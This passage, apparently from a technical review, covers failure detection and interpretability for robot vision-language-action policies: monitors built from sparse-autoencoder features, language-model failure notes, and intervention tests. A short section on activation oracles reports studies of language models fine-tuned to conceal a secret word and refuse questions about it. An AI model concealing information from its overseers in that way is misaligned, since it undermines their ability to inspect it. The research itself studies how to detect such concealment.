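A real alarm is also harder to interpret than the invented one. In one attempt by OpenVLA to pick up the black bowl, the alarm came at step 66, which was 32 steps after the onset. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30%, and a forward movement that the policy had just output contributed 13%. The largest share, 32%, came from a group of features that are active in every ordinary frame but had turned off. MIND groups these features on a separate line, so the largest part of the explanation was that something normal was missing, with no concept to identify it.

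The ranking could also depend on which attempts the monitor was trained on, especially if two features usually activate together, because training can then give the weight to either. Ahmed and colleagues refitted the monitor 20 times on resampled data. For a typical alarm, the concept that originally ranked first stayed in the top three in 90 to 95% of the refits.

### Detection results in simulation

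Ahmed and colleagues compared the named features with a monitor that used all the activations. The table gives the AUROC for each and, in brackets, the share of successful attempts that had a false alarm.

| Policy and task | All activations | Named features | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) | 0.93 (9%) |
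| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) | 0.97 (2%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) | |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) | |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) | |

The main result is that restricting the monitor to named features reduces its accuracy little or not at all. The evidence that it improves detection is weaker. For π0.5, the difference between 0.991 and 0.988 is well within the margin of error. There were 88 successful test attempts, so a drop in false alarms from 6% to 3% means about three false alarms instead of five. The monitor restricted to named features did detect failures sooner, with a median delay of 10 steps compared with 25, and it caught more of them, 99% compared with 95%.

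These monitors detect more than whether an attempt is taking too long. A rule based only on time raised an alarm once an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of the successful ones. Its median delay was 158 steps for π0.5. For OpenVLA, it was between 49 and 148 steps, compared with 17 to 28 for the named features.

The low scores for LingBot-VLA are partly due to the test design. Ahmed and colleagues scored only the first eight frames of the pot task and the first six of the bell task, to stop the monitors from using the length of an attempt. In the pot task, 58 of the 91 failures happened after both arms had grasped the pot, too late to appear in those frames.

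The split works only for the linear monitor, so some of these results have no exact explanation. The combined score is the largest of three scores, after they are put on a common scale: a linear score, one calculated per action position, and one from a tree model. The named-feature result for π0.5 also comes from a tree model.

A tree model makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, so the effect of one feature can depend on another. Suppose it adds 3 points to the score if "gripper closes next" is on and "gripper near the bowl" is off, and adds nothing otherwise. Changing either feature would remove all 3 points. Crediting each feature with 3 points would total 6, and the model provides no unique way to divide the 3 points. An engineer who wants an exact split would have to use the linear monitor, which had AUROCs of 0.89 to 1.00 on OpenVLA, and give up the higher scores of the combined version.

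### Short recordings of failures on the physical robot

Detection was much less reliable on the physical robot running π0.5. The robot failed in 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and in 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. Because there were so few attempts, Ahmed and colleagues tested each one using a monitor trained on all the others.

| Task | All activations | Named features | 95% interval for named features |
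|---|---|---|---|
| Pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.95 |
| Cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.86 |

Both intervals include 0.5, so the named features may have done no better than chance, and the same is true of the monitors that used all the activations.

Some variants scored higher. On the pot task, the best one had an AUROC of 0.84. It caught 8 of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, and raised one false alarm in eight successes. On the cups, the best variant had an AUROC of 0.70 and also caught 8 failures, including all six on the second cup but none of the four on the first. Ahmed and colleagues fixed the list of variants before fitting any of them but picked the best one for each task after seeing the results, so these figures are optimistic. The combined score that did well on OpenVLA reached only 0.68 on the pot task and 0.43 on the cups.

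Ahmed and colleagues blame the short recordings of the failures. The operator stopped the robot about two seconds after something went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt came after the onset. In OpenVLA's simulated failures, which ran to the step limit, the share was 64 to 66%. A monitor that learns from frames after the onset therefore has much less training data and time to raise an alarm on the physical robot.

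They also checked whether the small number of attempts could be the reason. When they trained OpenVLA's monitor on as few attempts as they had for the physical robot, its median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. When they trained the physical robot's monitors on 6, 10 or 14 attempts, the results did not improve with more attempts. The number of attempts is therefore a less likely explanation, but these checks don't isolate the effect of the short recordings, because the two setups also differ in policy, tasks and whether the robot is simulated or real. A more direct test would be to cut off OpenVLA's simulated failures two seconds after the onset and measure how far the AUROC falls.

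## Turning the internal record into a written explanation

When an alarm goes off, the engineer has a record of which named features were on at each step. For the example attempt at the bowl task, part of it might look like this (the steps are made up):

| Concept | Steps at which its features were on |
|---|---|
| "Gripper closes next" | 61 to 65 |
| "Gripper near the bowl" | Never |
| "Bowl grasped" | 66 to 120 |
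| "Arm goes up next" | 67 to 90 |

A real record has far more rows, and few readers could make sense of them. A program can use fixed templates to turn the rows into sentences, or a language model can write a note from them. Researchers can also train a decoder to answer questions about the activations without using named features.

A template is a sentence with gaps, which the program fills from the record:

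> At step 61, the policy decided to close the gripper while "gripper near the bowl" was off.

A sentence produced from a sound template can be wrong only if the record is wrong. But someone has to write a template for every pattern worth reporting, and a bystander gets the same stiff sentences as an engineer.

### A language model confined to the record

MIND, the method that Ahmed and colleagues built to name features and raise alarms, gives the writing to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with seven billion parameters. The model receives no images and no activations, only text from the monitor:

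- the instruction
- the steps during which each named concept was on
- what a successful attempt would already show by that step
- the step of the alarm
- the concepts that contributed most to the alarm

The prompt forbids any concept outside this list, so the model can't attribute the failure to a greasy rim, for example. If a concept's features never activated, the model must write in the note that the policy did not represent that concept. It can write that the policy did not represent the bowl as grasped, but not that the robot failed to grasp the bowl. The model always outputs its most probable next word (greedy decoding), so the same record always produces the same note.

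The model can still make mistakes within these limits. For example, it could write that the policy closed the gripper because it represented the bowl as grasped, although the closing decision came first in the record. That sentence contains only permitted concepts, and greedy decoding would reproduce it every time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore check each note against the record. On OpenVLA, the language model wrote 69 to 88% of the final notes, depending on the group of tasks. The other 12 to 31% were fixed sentences built from the same record, so MIND also uses templates.

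### The note on the black bowl

One of these notes concerns the OpenVLA attempt from the previous section, in which the alarm went off at step 66. No feature for "bowl grasped" ever activated.

According to the note, the policy decided to close the gripper five times, but its "gripper closed" feature never stayed on, and its "lifted" feature was on only from step 60 to step 79. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as closing too early, because the policy decided to close before it represented what normally comes first. The note is more useful than the split of the alarm score because it shows these repeated decisions.

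The note also doesn't explain why "lifted" was on for 20 steps when "bowl grasped" never was, since a gripper can't normally lift a bowl without grasping it. The "lifted" feature may have fired by mistake, the "bowl grasped" feature may have missed a grasp that the policy did represent, or the policy may have represented a lift without a grasp. An engineer would need other evidence to decide between these. The note covers 13 steps after the alarm, so the robot could not have produced it when the alarm went off.

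### Checking the notes

Ahmed and colleagues first checked whether the language model had read the record correctly. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of its answers matched the record. It also called 11 of 12 successful attempts normal. For π0.5 in simulation, 75% of the answers matched. A correct template would score 100% on this check, so the errors come from using a language model.

They also checked whether the note named the right type of failure. In simulation, they compared it with the type given by the simulator. On the physical robot, they used the automatic labels, which could determine the type for only 8 of the 11 failures with the pot and lid because the hand hid the lid in the other three. The table also shows the results of a mechanical rule that derives the type of failure from the same record.

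| Policy and task | Failures | Right type, language model | Right type, rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | All detected failures | 33% | 36% |
| π0.5, physical pot and lid, best feature per concept | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| π0.5, physical pot and lid, all named features | 8 | 1 | 3 |

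The similar totals on OpenVLA (15 and 16 of 48) are not independent, because the prompt includes the rule's answer and the model kept it in 41 cases.

On the physical robot, the model labeled 7 of the 8 successful pot-and-lid attempts as normal. With the cups, it identified the right failure in 4 of 10 cases but labeled only one or two of the 8 successes as normal. A note that reports a failure after nearly every success is of little use, even if it sometimes identifies the right type of failure.

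Ahmed and colleagues attribute the wrong failure types to the list of concepts. They reason that a mechanical rule can't misread the record, so if it does no better than the language model, the record must lack the necessary information. For example, if the list had no concept for releasing the bowl, a robot that dropped the bowl beside the plate could leave the same record as one that never let go of it, and nobody could tell from the record which failure had occurred.

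This is plausible, but the results don't establish it. A better rule might get more out of the same record. The features can also be wrong about concepts that are on the list. When the researchers kept only the best feature for each concept on the physical robot, the model's score rose from 1 to 3 out of 8. Removing features can't add a missing concept, so false firings probably caused some of the errors, although a gain of two cases is very little evidence. For π0.5 in simulation, Ahmed and colleagues give another reason: the stages that separate the types of failure are not linearly present in its action expert. A longer list would not help there unless the features came from another part of the policy.

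A direct test would replace the features' readings with the simulator's true values for the same concepts and reapply the rule. If the rule still chose the wrong type, the list would be too short. If it chose the right one, the problem would be in the features or in what the policy represented.

A note that disagrees with the simulator may still be faithful, and one that matches the record may not be. Foutter and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can assess from observed outputs, from mechanistic faithfulness, which they need interventions to test. Comparing notes with a record can at best support a claim of behavioural faithfulness.

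Ahmed and colleagues did not test an observer on the same failures, so their results don't show whether the notes are better than an explanation based on video. KITE's results aren't comparable because it answered multiple-choice questions about other robots' failures. Besch and colleagues came closer to this comparison with the wheelchair arm, where the same vision-language model explained failures much better with the robot's records than without them. But those records contained symbols, not features read from a learned policy. On the 48 OpenVLA failures, an observer might well identify the type more accurately than the notes, because most types describe something visible. The notes would be more likely to have an advantage in identifying causes inside the policy, which the simulator's verdict doesn't cover.

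### When a feature stays off

MIND's explanation of the bowl failure depends on a feature being off. If "gripper closes next" is on and "gripper near the bowl" is off, MIND reports that the gripper closed too early. But if the policy did represent the gripper as near the bowl and the feature failed to detect this, the policy had misjudged the position, and a single missed reading would lead the engineer to make the wrong repair.

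Such misses may be common, because a named feature can be off in up to 95% of the frames where its concept is true (a recall of 0.05). Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that the policy represented "gripper near the bowl", and that the feature never fires by mistake. If the feature is off in a frame, the chance becomes

(1 − R) / (2 − R)

where R is the feature's recall.

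| Recall | Chance that the policy represented the concept although the feature is off |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9% |

At the lowest recall that MIND accepts, the feature being off tells the engineer almost nothing.

A feature staying off for longer is better evidence that its concept is absent, but it is hard to say how much better. If a feature with a recall of 0.05 missed frames independently, it would stay off through 40 frames in which the concept was present only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). But misses in neighbouring frames are probably related. For example, a feature that responds only to grasps at the rim would stay off throughout a grasp at the base. MIND's notes describe whole attempts, such as one in which "bowl grasped" never came on, so the relevant figure is the share of attempts with a real grasp in which at least one "bowl grasped" feature comes on.

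That share could be much higher than the recall of a single feature, because several features can have the same name and one may fire where another doesn't. The monitor should also miss fewer cases than the recall suggests, because it counts even weak activations. Finally, the recall compares the feature with the scene, so some apparent misses may be moments when the policy did not represent the concept.

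Probes show that a policy can carry information that no named feature covers. On the physical robot, a linear probe could read every concept from π0.5's backbone in new attempts, but only some of those concepts had named features at the last word of the instruction. For the rest, no named feature could activate there, whatever the policy represented. The probe's success doesn't prove that the policy represented a concept, though, because probing the backbone of an untrained copy also gave a fairly high AUROC.

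MIND's instruction to report silence as something the policy did not represent is therefore too strong for many features. A report could adjust its wording to the evidence:

| Evidence | Wording in the report |
|---|---|
| The features are off, they rarely miss a grasp in test attempts, and a probe also reads no grasp | "The policy probably did not represent the bowl as grasped." |
| The features are off, but they often miss grasps | "No 'bowl grasped' feature came on. These features often miss grasps, so the policy may still have represented one." |
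| The features are off, but a probe reads a grasp | "The features and the probe disagree about whether the policy represented a grasp." |
| No feature has this name | "The record does not cover whether the policy represented a grasp." |

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its answers aren't confined to a list of causes, so it could mention one that a list leaves out. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) tested the idea on language models. An engineer could in principle ask such an oracle why the gripper is about to close.

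The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the activation v to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 20) points along the second coordinate, so the program adds (0, 5) to h and gets (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would give the same result, because the formula keeps only the activation's direction. The oracle can therefore accept activations of very different lengths, but it loses any information carried by the length.

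Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some asked about instructions the other model had received, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the activations, which requires no human labels because the text supplies the answers.

In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word it had been trained never to say. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The oracles matched or beat the best other method on three of four tasks. They also often guessed wrong, and because they were not trained to express uncertainty, they usually gave an answer even when they had little evidence for it.

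*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes a simple way to filter out bad guesses. The researchers asked the oracle for the secret word ten times, with some randomness in the answers, and kept a word only if at least eight answers agreed. Without the filter, 46.6% of the answers were right. With it, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. This could be worthwhile for a failure report, since "unknown" does less harm than a wrong cause. However, an oracle with a consistent bias could repeat the same wrong answer and pass the filter.

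Bauer and colleagues also report that some oracles tended to answer "No" to everything. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle answered correctly only half the time, although the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases fairly well (AUROC 0.83). If an engineer asked such an oracle whether a robot's policy represented the bowl as grasped, a "No" would be as hard to interpret as an inactive feature.

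The other problem is text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer as anyone who had read that text would. An oracle for a robot could do the same with the scene. It could work out from the image patches that the gripper is short of the bowl and then guess the cause. Its answer would then be an observer explanation. Testing the oracle on attempts that look the same on camera but differ inside the policy would reveal this.

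### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model it will explain can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), trained an oracle on each copy, and asked the oracles for the hidden words. The table shows the results for copies that gave hints about their word and were trained only on this word game.

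| The oracle learned from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| The copy hiding this word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the matching copy did worst. All the oracles did worse on copies that had learned to refuse questions about their word, and the differences between the oracles were smaller there.

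A linear probe could still identify the missing word from the oracle's own activations at a layer close to the output, far more often than by chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effect of the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle, the word became more likely again. The oracle therefore carried the information but did not turn it into an answer. It may have learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout training but hardly ever useful for answering the questions.

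If the same thing happened with a robot, an oracle trained on the bowl task might ignore the plate, which is in every frame. It would then leave out the cause whenever the plate triggered the early closure. This is speculation, since the experiment covered one language model and five words. Before relying on an oracle, an engineer could ask it about facts that are always true in the training data and compare its answers with a probe's.

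### Decoders for robot policies

There appears to be no activation oracle for a robot policy yet. The nearest equivalent is the policy in *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026), which replaces about 250 tokens of written reasoning with six vectors. A small language model called a verbalizer can turn these vectors into text. During training, the verbalizer learned to reproduce the best of a teacher model's written reasoning. The policy then learned to produce vectors that led the verbalizer to favour good reasoning over bad.

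Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions. They point out that these errors don't affect the robot's movements, because the robot runs without the verbalizer. That independence is a weakness in a failure report, because the text can be wrong without any visible effect on the robot. The part that produces the movements also uses the results at five further positions, which encode the planned path, rather than reading the six vectors directly. Even an accurate description would therefore cover an earlier stage of the computation and could miss an error in the final command.

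*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes driving policies with similar parts, a few internal positions explicitly trained to carry information about future movements or scenes. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) decodes a language model's hidden plans into text, and warns that such text can be fluent but incorrect, or can fail to describe the computation behind an answer. These decoders all depend on vectors that training made readable, so they would not work on an existing policy such as OpenVLA, which has none.

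In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) attach words to ordinary activations. They group the activations of the robot policy GR00T N1.5 into clusters of similar internal states and extract concepts that describe each cluster. These descriptions don't answer questions about a particular failure.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, warn that when a language model describes an activation freely, familiar word associations can override what the activation contains. Their method, Concept Lens, therefore has the model propose an open list of candidate concepts, then uses a fixed test to score how well each one matches the activation. Across five models, the right concept ranked in the top ten in 23 to 62% of cases. This rose to 80 to 99% when the researchers added the right concept to the list, which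 shows that the scoring worked well and that missing candidates were a major limit. Ahmed and colleagues claim that the concept list is what limits their notes, but they have no comparable result to support this.

An engineer could use the same division of labour for the bowl failure. A language model could look at the attempt and suggest causes not on MIND's list, such as the plate reaching a certain part of the image. The engineer would then label each suggested cause in recorded attempts, train a probe for it, and include it in the report only if the probe passed the usual controls.

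## Testing whether the policy acts on what the report says

A policy can encode a fact in its activations without using it, so researchers have to change those activations and watch what the robot does to find out whether the fact affected its behavior.

### A correct reading and the wrong object

*Encoded but Not in Control* describes policies that encoded the right target internally but still took the wrong object. The researchers used ten simulated LIBERO scenes, each with a basket and six objects, one of which was the target in the original task. They changed only the target's name in the instruction, for example from ketchup to milk. The new target was always visible and within reach.

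They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. They repeated the test with the VLAs on physical robots in six scenes.

| Policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
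| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, physical | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, physical | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The policies did make some use of language. With a random sentence as the instruction, π0.5's success at the original tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in these scenes, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene alone doesn't show which task to do. But when random nouns replaced the object names, success in the object scenes was still 96.6%. Similarly, when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

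The researchers then trained linear probes to read the target from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly, but they read the average activation over the words of the instruction, which included the object's name. They were about as accurate before the policies were fine-tuned on these tasks. The name was therefore still readable at the instruction, but the probes don't show that it reached the part of the policy that produces movements.

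Suppose a robot is asked for the milk, takes the ketchup, and then reports, "I knew which object you meant." The report is true in the sense that a probe could decode "milk" from the activations. But this doesn't explain the failure, because a probe would also decode "milk" in the few trials where the robot took the milk. An engineer might conclude from the report that the robot had trouble grasping the milk, and record more demonstrations of grasping it.

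A useful report would explain why the robot reached for the ketchup. The paper contains some clues. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's activations at the instruction tokens clustered by target object, but afterwards those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. On LIBERO, the instruction supplied only 26 to 28% of the input to π0.5's action expert, by an attention-based measure. In one example, attention from the words "BBQ sauce" went to the tomato sauce, which the robot then grasped.

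All this fits a policy that learned to choose the object from the scene. But the researchers do not claim to have found the causal mechanism, and it is hard to know whether 26% is too little for a handful of words. They also decoded the planned movement at each layer and found that naming another object in the scene changed the plan. They measured only the size of the change, so the plan may not have moved closer to the newly named object.

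### Four kinds of intervention

The table lists four ways to test a report, starting with the one that reveals least about a particular failure. The last column gives a sentence that a positive result would support in the bowl example.

| Intervention | What the engineer does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping a feature | Holds it at a fixed value while the robot runs | "Forcing this feature on makes the gripper close." |
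| Moving activations | Records them in one run and writes them into another | "These activations are enough to make the gripper close early in an attempt that would otherwise succeed." |
| Patching one component | Replaces the output of a single layer or part with its value from another run | "The difference between the failed run and a good one passes through this layer." |
| Correcting a state | Changes the suspected cause in the failed attempt and lets the robot continue | "With the closing decision delayed, the robot grasped the bowl." |

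Only a correction applied to the failed attempt can show that the failure depended on the stated cause. The other three tests can show that the policy can act on something, but not that it did so in the failed attempt.

### Clamping a feature

Before the work on sparse autoencoders described earlier, Häon, Stocking and colleagues steered policies with single neurons in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Each neuron in the layers they studied adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. They translated these vectors into words from the model's vocabulary and picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons whose words suggested "fast" or "slow". Then they held the activity of each group at a fixed value while OpenVLA carried out ten long LIBERO tasks.

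On average, the robot's hand moved 28% further with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. The groups had the same size and strength in each comparison, so the difference must come from which neurons they contained. The effect varied between settings from almost nothing to large (a standardised difference of −0.09 to 1.42). Neurons for "up" in late layers shifted the hand about twelve times as far as those in early layers.

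Ahmed and colleagues clamped the sparse-autoencoder features that MIND had labeled, holding one OpenVLA feature at 1.5 times its highest value during the autoencoder's training. The robot then ran a task not used in any part of MIND, with six to eight starting scenes. For 6 of the 14 clamps, the table shows the share of steps on which the policy moved in the direction given by the feature's label.

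| Concept and task group | No clamp | Named feature | Other features, same multiple | Random direction, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move +y, Goal | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Move +x, Spatial | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Move −x, Spatial | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Turn the hand, Goal | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Move down, Spatial | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Move down, Object | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

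For 12 of the 14 motion concepts, the share rose from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. The controls raised it by at most 0.08 for these concepts. After 20 steps, the clamped arm was typically 5 to 22 cm from where it would otherwise have been. The two weaker results were both for moving down, but the combined direction of all features with that name raised the share to 1.00.

Combining features does not always help. For moving in the −x direction on Spatial, one feature raised the share to 0.99, but the combined direction reached only 0.20. Features with the same name can have different effects, so a successful clamp on one is weak evidence about the others. Some of the clamped features may also have lacked a confirmed name, because when no name for a concept had held up on new attempts, Ahmed and colleagues clamped the feature that matched the concept best, provided its precision was above 0.5.

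Clamping a feature at 1.5 times its usual maximum shows that it can drive the arm, but the feature might have little influence at its normal strength. Switching the feature off to see whether the movement stops can also mislead. Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single feature made no difference in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the policy. They attribute this to several features carrying the same concept. But in π0.5's action expert, switching off one feature often stopped the policy from working, as Jin and colleagues also found. If the robot stops grasping bowls when a feature is off, an engineer should check that it can still do other things.

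For the bowl failure, the larger problem is that nobody clamped the relevant concepts. All 14 OpenVLA clamps targeted decisions to move or turn the arm. None targeted a decision to close the gripper or a state concept, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "bowl grasped". MIND's explanation of an early closure therefore uses concepts whose influence on the policy is still untested. All the clamps were also done in simulation.

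An engineer could test such a report with existing methods, by clamping the policy's "bowl grasped" representation on while the gripper is empty and checking whether the arm lifts. If it does, the policy acts on that representation, and the explanation "the arm went up because the policy represented the bowl as grasped" becomes much more credible.

### When a clamp reverses the name

On π0.5, the clamp had the opposite effect. Ahmed and colleagues clamped a feature named for moving in the +x direction, and the share of steps in that direction fell from 0.36 to 0.06. The share was 0.48 when they clamped random features at the same strength.

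Ahmed and colleagues examined nine named features of this kind, and the names were right 91 to 99% of the time when the features fired, so the feature's name was not simply wrong. They compared each feature with the gradient of the action, the direction in which a small change to the activation increases the movement most. All nine pointed slightly against it, with cosines from −0.08 to −0.26, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. These values are small, but two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.03. Probes trained with labels also pointed against the gradient, so the sparse autoencoder is not the cause.

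Of the 20 features most closely aligned with the gradient for +x, 14 were labeled −x. They were poor predictors, with precision between 0.04 and 0.37, and would not have qualified for a name under MIND's rule. Yet clamping one of them raised the share of +x steps from 0.36 to 1.00 and reduced the task's success rate from 100% to zero.

It may seem odd that a feature can predict a movement and cause the opposite one. One possible explanation is the way the action expert refines a chunk of movements in ten steps. Suppose the expert is heading for a movement a, and the unfinished chunk is currently at A(τ). The ideal correction is then

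v = (a − A(τ)) / (1 − τ)

Late in the process, the unfinished chunk A(τ) already resembles the finished movement, so a feature that tracks A(τ) predicts the movement well. But A(τ) has a minus sign in the formula, so forcing the feature up makes the expert correct as if the chunk had overshot.

For example, suppose a is 1.0 and the chunk is at 0.8 when τ is 0.8. The correction is 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the chunk moves to 0.9 and then to 1.0. If a clamp instead makes the expert compute as if the chunk were at 2.0, the correction becomes −1/0.2 = −5, which moves the chunk from 0.8 to 0.3. In the last step, the correction is −1/0.1 = −10, and the chunk ends at −0.7. The arm moves in the −x direction although the "+x" feature is at its maximum.

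Ahmed and colleagues did not test this explanation, and conclude only that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions. On the physical robot, they found that 57 to 59% of the variance in the action expert's final step copies the movement it is producing, which is consistent with this explanation. Training probes at the first of the ten steps, when the chunk is still pure noise, would test it more directly by showing whether those probes also point the wrong way.

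Whatever the cause, the reversal means that a feature's name is reliable evidence of what the policy was about to do, such as move in the +x direction, but not of why the arm moved. A repair that assumes the feature caused the movement could have the opposite of its intended effect. For example, the probe for closing the gripper on π0.5 also pointed against the gradient, so if an engineer suppressed a "gripper closes next" feature to prevent early closures, the gripper might close even sooner.

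Nothing in the results of the clamps on OpenVLA suggested this, so an engineer has to repeat the test on the policy that failed, even if the same method passed on another policy.

### Moving activations from one run to another

Whereas a clamp changes one feature, Grant and colleagues replaced whole activations in the replay experiments described at the start, in which π0.5 followed the path of a recorded task while the camera showed a different scene. They overwrote the activations at layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at all 50 action positions.

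At each step, they compared the new movement with those of both tasks. The step counted for the recorded task if the new movement's cosine similarity to that task's movement was more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the other's. They excluded steps where the difference was smaller. By this formula, the 99.6% reported for π0.5 is a share of steps, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of attempts. Only 0.3% of π0.5's steps were excluded, which barely affects the result. For X-VLA, 60% were excluded, so its 99.8% describes the remaining 40%.

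The effect was weaker in other policies. GR00T N1.5 followed the recorded task in 57.0% of the steps that counted, and SmolVLA in 52.1%. In SmolVLA, activations from the network's action expert carried over in 78.6% of cases and those from its backbone in 25.6%. The arm reached for the wrong places with the expert's activations and tended to stall with the backbone's.

Grant and colleagues also ran controls on a physical arm in two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks.

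| What the researchers wrote into the action expert | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| A random direction of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

These controls show that not just any disturbance produces the other task. But the choice of layers makes the result less informative about how the policy works. The action expert has 18 layers, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two if the count starts at zero. Overwriting them at every action position is close to replaying the recorded commands. On the physical arm, the researchers also reused the random noise from which the recorded movements had started, which makes the test even more like a replay. The arm repeating its old path is therefore weak evidence about what the earlier layers computed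 from the new scene.

The same caution applies to the bowl failure. An engineer could record the activations from the failed attempt and copy them into an attempt that would normally succeed. If the gripper then closed early, the cause or its effects would be somewhere in those activations. Copying late layers would almost guarantee this result, so it would be more informative to start with the backbone and find the earliest layer at which the failure carries over. Even then, the activations would contain the bowl's position, the timing and the target, so the result would not show which of them mattered.

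### Patching one layer at a time

Patching narrows the search. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied it to the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 steps from recorded LIBERO demonstrations. They ran each policy once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one, for example with "left" changed to "right". Then they ran the altered version again, but restored one layer's activation from the correct run. The effect of layer ℓ is

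effect(ℓ) = error with layer ℓ restored − error with the altered instruction

The error measures how far the policy's output is from the demonstration. Suppose it is 0.10 with the correct instruction and 0.50 with the altered one. If restoring layer 5 brings it down to 0.20, the effect is −0.30. Restoring that one layer removes three quarters of the error added by the altered instruction, which means that much of the difference between the instructions passes through it.

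Activation patching is slow for a large network because each layer needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the layers from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the error. This assumes that the error changes linearly with each activation. If the error responds only after a large change in a layer's activation, the gradient at the starting point is close to zero and so is the estimate, even though restoring the layer would change the error.

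The shortcut worked for only one of the two policies. Its estimates correlated strongly with the true effects for GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (r = 0.09). For changes of direction in π0.5, it predicted effects with the wrong sign. Ahmed and colleagues confirmed with a clamp that the name for +x is reversed, but their evidence that the name for closing the gripper is reversed comes from a gradient, which may be a poor guide to large changes in π0.5.

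In GR00T N1.7, altered instructions had their largest effects in the early layers. Reversing a direction in the instruction had some of the strongest effects, although it barely changed the overall pattern of the activations. An engineer looking for the cause of a failure therefore can't assume that it lies in the layer that changed most. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene affected both policies relatively little, which agrees with the results for random nouns in *Encoded but Not in Control*.

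Wulff and Cangelosi used only recorded data, so the robot never faced the consequences of a changed movement. They also compared every output with the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly went right when the instruction changed to "right" would be given a larger error. Their results therefore show where language affects the action, but not whether the policy uses it correctly.

An engineer could apply activation patching to the bowl failure by pairing it with a successful attempt that starts from almost the same scene. If copying one layer's activations from the successful attempt into the failed one delayed the closing command, the engineer could look at the named features in that layer. But this result would only show which layer affects the command, and the report would still need evidence that the policy acted on the concept it names.

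### Correcting the suspected cause

A repair test changes the state that the report identifies as the cause and checks whether the failure disappears. In the closest example, Grant and colleagues created the failure themselves by giving π0.5 an empty instruction. They then inserted backbone activations recorded with the correct instruction, in 50 attempts per task group.

| LIBERO task group | Correct instruction | Empty instruction | Empty instruction, recorded activations |
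|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 90% | 6% | 80% |
| Object | 92% | 22% | 70% |
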